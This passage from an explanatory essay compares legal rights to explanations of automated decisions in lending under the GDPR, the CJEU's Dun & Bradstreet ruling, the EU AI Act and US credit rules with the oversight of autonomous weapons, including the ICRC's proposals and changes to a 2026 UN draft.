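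The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, takes the strictest position. In 2021 it called for a legal ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and limits on the rest. The ICRC can recommend rules but cannot make them. The first ban concerns a weapon's effects, so it could still allow a simple missile that reliably homes in on radars, even if the operator knew little about its electronics. The ICRC and Wood therefore disagree less about such weapons than it first appears. They differ more over advanced systems, because Wood would accept a handler who can predict what a system will do but cannot explain it.

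UN talks in Geneva have recently moved away from the ICRC's position. In September 2026 the US and Russian delegations secured the removal of several safeguards from a draft text on autonomous weapons, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report. The deleted passages required systems to operate "predictably" and "reliably", and a person to verify a target selected by AI before a strike. Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian account of the same report, adds that the changes were made on the last day, in about 15 hours of closed talks. The talks are advisory, and the draft would not yet have bound any state even with the deleted passages. Delegations are due to meet again in November to decide whether the talks should lead to a formal mandate or a treaty.

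### What a bank owes a refused applicant

A refused loan applicant has a legal right to ask for an explanation, which the defence policies do not offer to people outside the armed forces. In the European Union, this right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where such decisions are allowed, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disputed whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision. The regulation's clearest reference to explaining a decision is in its preamble, which is not binding by itself.

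The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had judged CK insufficiently creditworthy. CK asked the agency how it had reached that result.

The court ruled that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to obtain the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation is enough. The court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell a person to what extent different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does.

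A bank might try to avoid these duties by having a loan officer sign each refusal, so that the decision is not "solely" automated. The same court had already limited that option in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Applicants would therefore keep their rights if the loan officer nearly always follows the score, but might lose them if the officer actually weighs it against other evidence.

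Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from organisations that use high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on such a system's output can require the organisation to explain clearly the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so the right would also cover a loan applicant whose loan officer weighed the system's score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

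Article 86's starting date, originally 2 August 2026, is now less clear. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on their chapter's definition of a high-risk system. An applicant may therefore not be able to use it before December 2027, though the GDPR's right already applies.

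American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Their duty to state the principal reasons, described earlier, comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B. A lender may instead tell the applicant that she can request the reasons. It cannot simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. But it may give a reason as short as "length of residence", without saying whether the residence was too short or how much it counted. The duty still applies if the lender cannot find out why its model refused someone.

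### A sufficient reason for refusing the loan

The applicant in the earlier example scored 54 of the 60 points she needed, and would have passed if her debt had been £11,000 instead of £16,000. Suppose the bank has to satisfy both the American rule and the EU court. The table compares four things the bank might tell her.

| What the bank tells her | American credit rule | EU court's reading of the GDPR |
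|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach our pass mark." | Not enough | Not enough |
| Every weight in the network | Not enough, because it does not identify the principal reasons | Not enough, because she cannot understand it |
| "Level of existing debt" | Enough, if debt was the principal reason | Probably not enough |
| "We scored your income and debt. You had 54 points and needed 60. With a debt of £11,000 instead of £16,000, you would have had 60." | Enough, if debt was the principal reason | Probably enough |

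The fourth answer is useful mainly because she can act on it. Suppose she repaid £5,000 last month and the credit agency has not yet recorded it. From that answer, she can see that the bank used the wrong figure and that the right one would have changed the result. If the figure was correct, she knows roughly how much debt to repay before she applies again. Had she been given only the shorter answer, "level of existing debt", she might have concluded that the bank simply disapproves of borrowers like her.

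The answer must also accurately describe the model's behaviour, so the bank should keep a record of its network's output for a debt of £11,000.

A true and specific reason lets the applicant contest her own refusal, but it cannot establish that the decision was fair. It does not show why £11,000 is a sensible limit for someone with her income. She also could not tell from her own case whether the network refuses women more often than men who repay equally well. A regulator would need the bank's records of outcomes for thousands of applicants to discover systematic discrimination of that kind.

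### Who may ask, and what secrecy allows

The people with the strongest claim to an explanation have different ways to seek one in the civilian and military domains. A loan applicant can write to the bank herself and complain to a regulator or a court if it does not answer. A commander explains an attack to her superiors, military investigators and sometimes a court or a legislature. A family whose house she attacked by mistake can press for an inquiry or compensation, but does not have the applicant's rights. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the GDPR does not cover activities outside EU law, such as national security.

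Both banks and armed forces have legitimate reasons to keep some details of how their models work secret. A bank may have spent years developing its model, and borrowers who know how it works may game it. An armed force has more to lose. If it revealed that its vehicle detector relies on roads, an enemy could avoid detection by parking off-road.

In CK's case, the EU court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot, as a rule, let companies refuse every request that touches a trade secret. In practice, a bank can often explain one refusal without revealing much, since "£11,000 instead of £16,000" discloses only one point in a very complicated model.

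Armed forces could use a similar arrangement, in which investigators with security clearance examine the full record and publish only their conclusions. The British directive already provides for internal disclosure by saying that, for high-risk products made with AI, information about how the AI was developed, used and tested should be available to the person who owns the risk of decisions based on those products. But the armed force usually decides who receives clearance and what they may publish, whereas the bank has to argue its case before an outsider. Secrecy can justify withholding a sensor's location from a bereaved family, but not withholding the image, the model version and the records behind a target from the investigators who have to establish why the family's house was hit.
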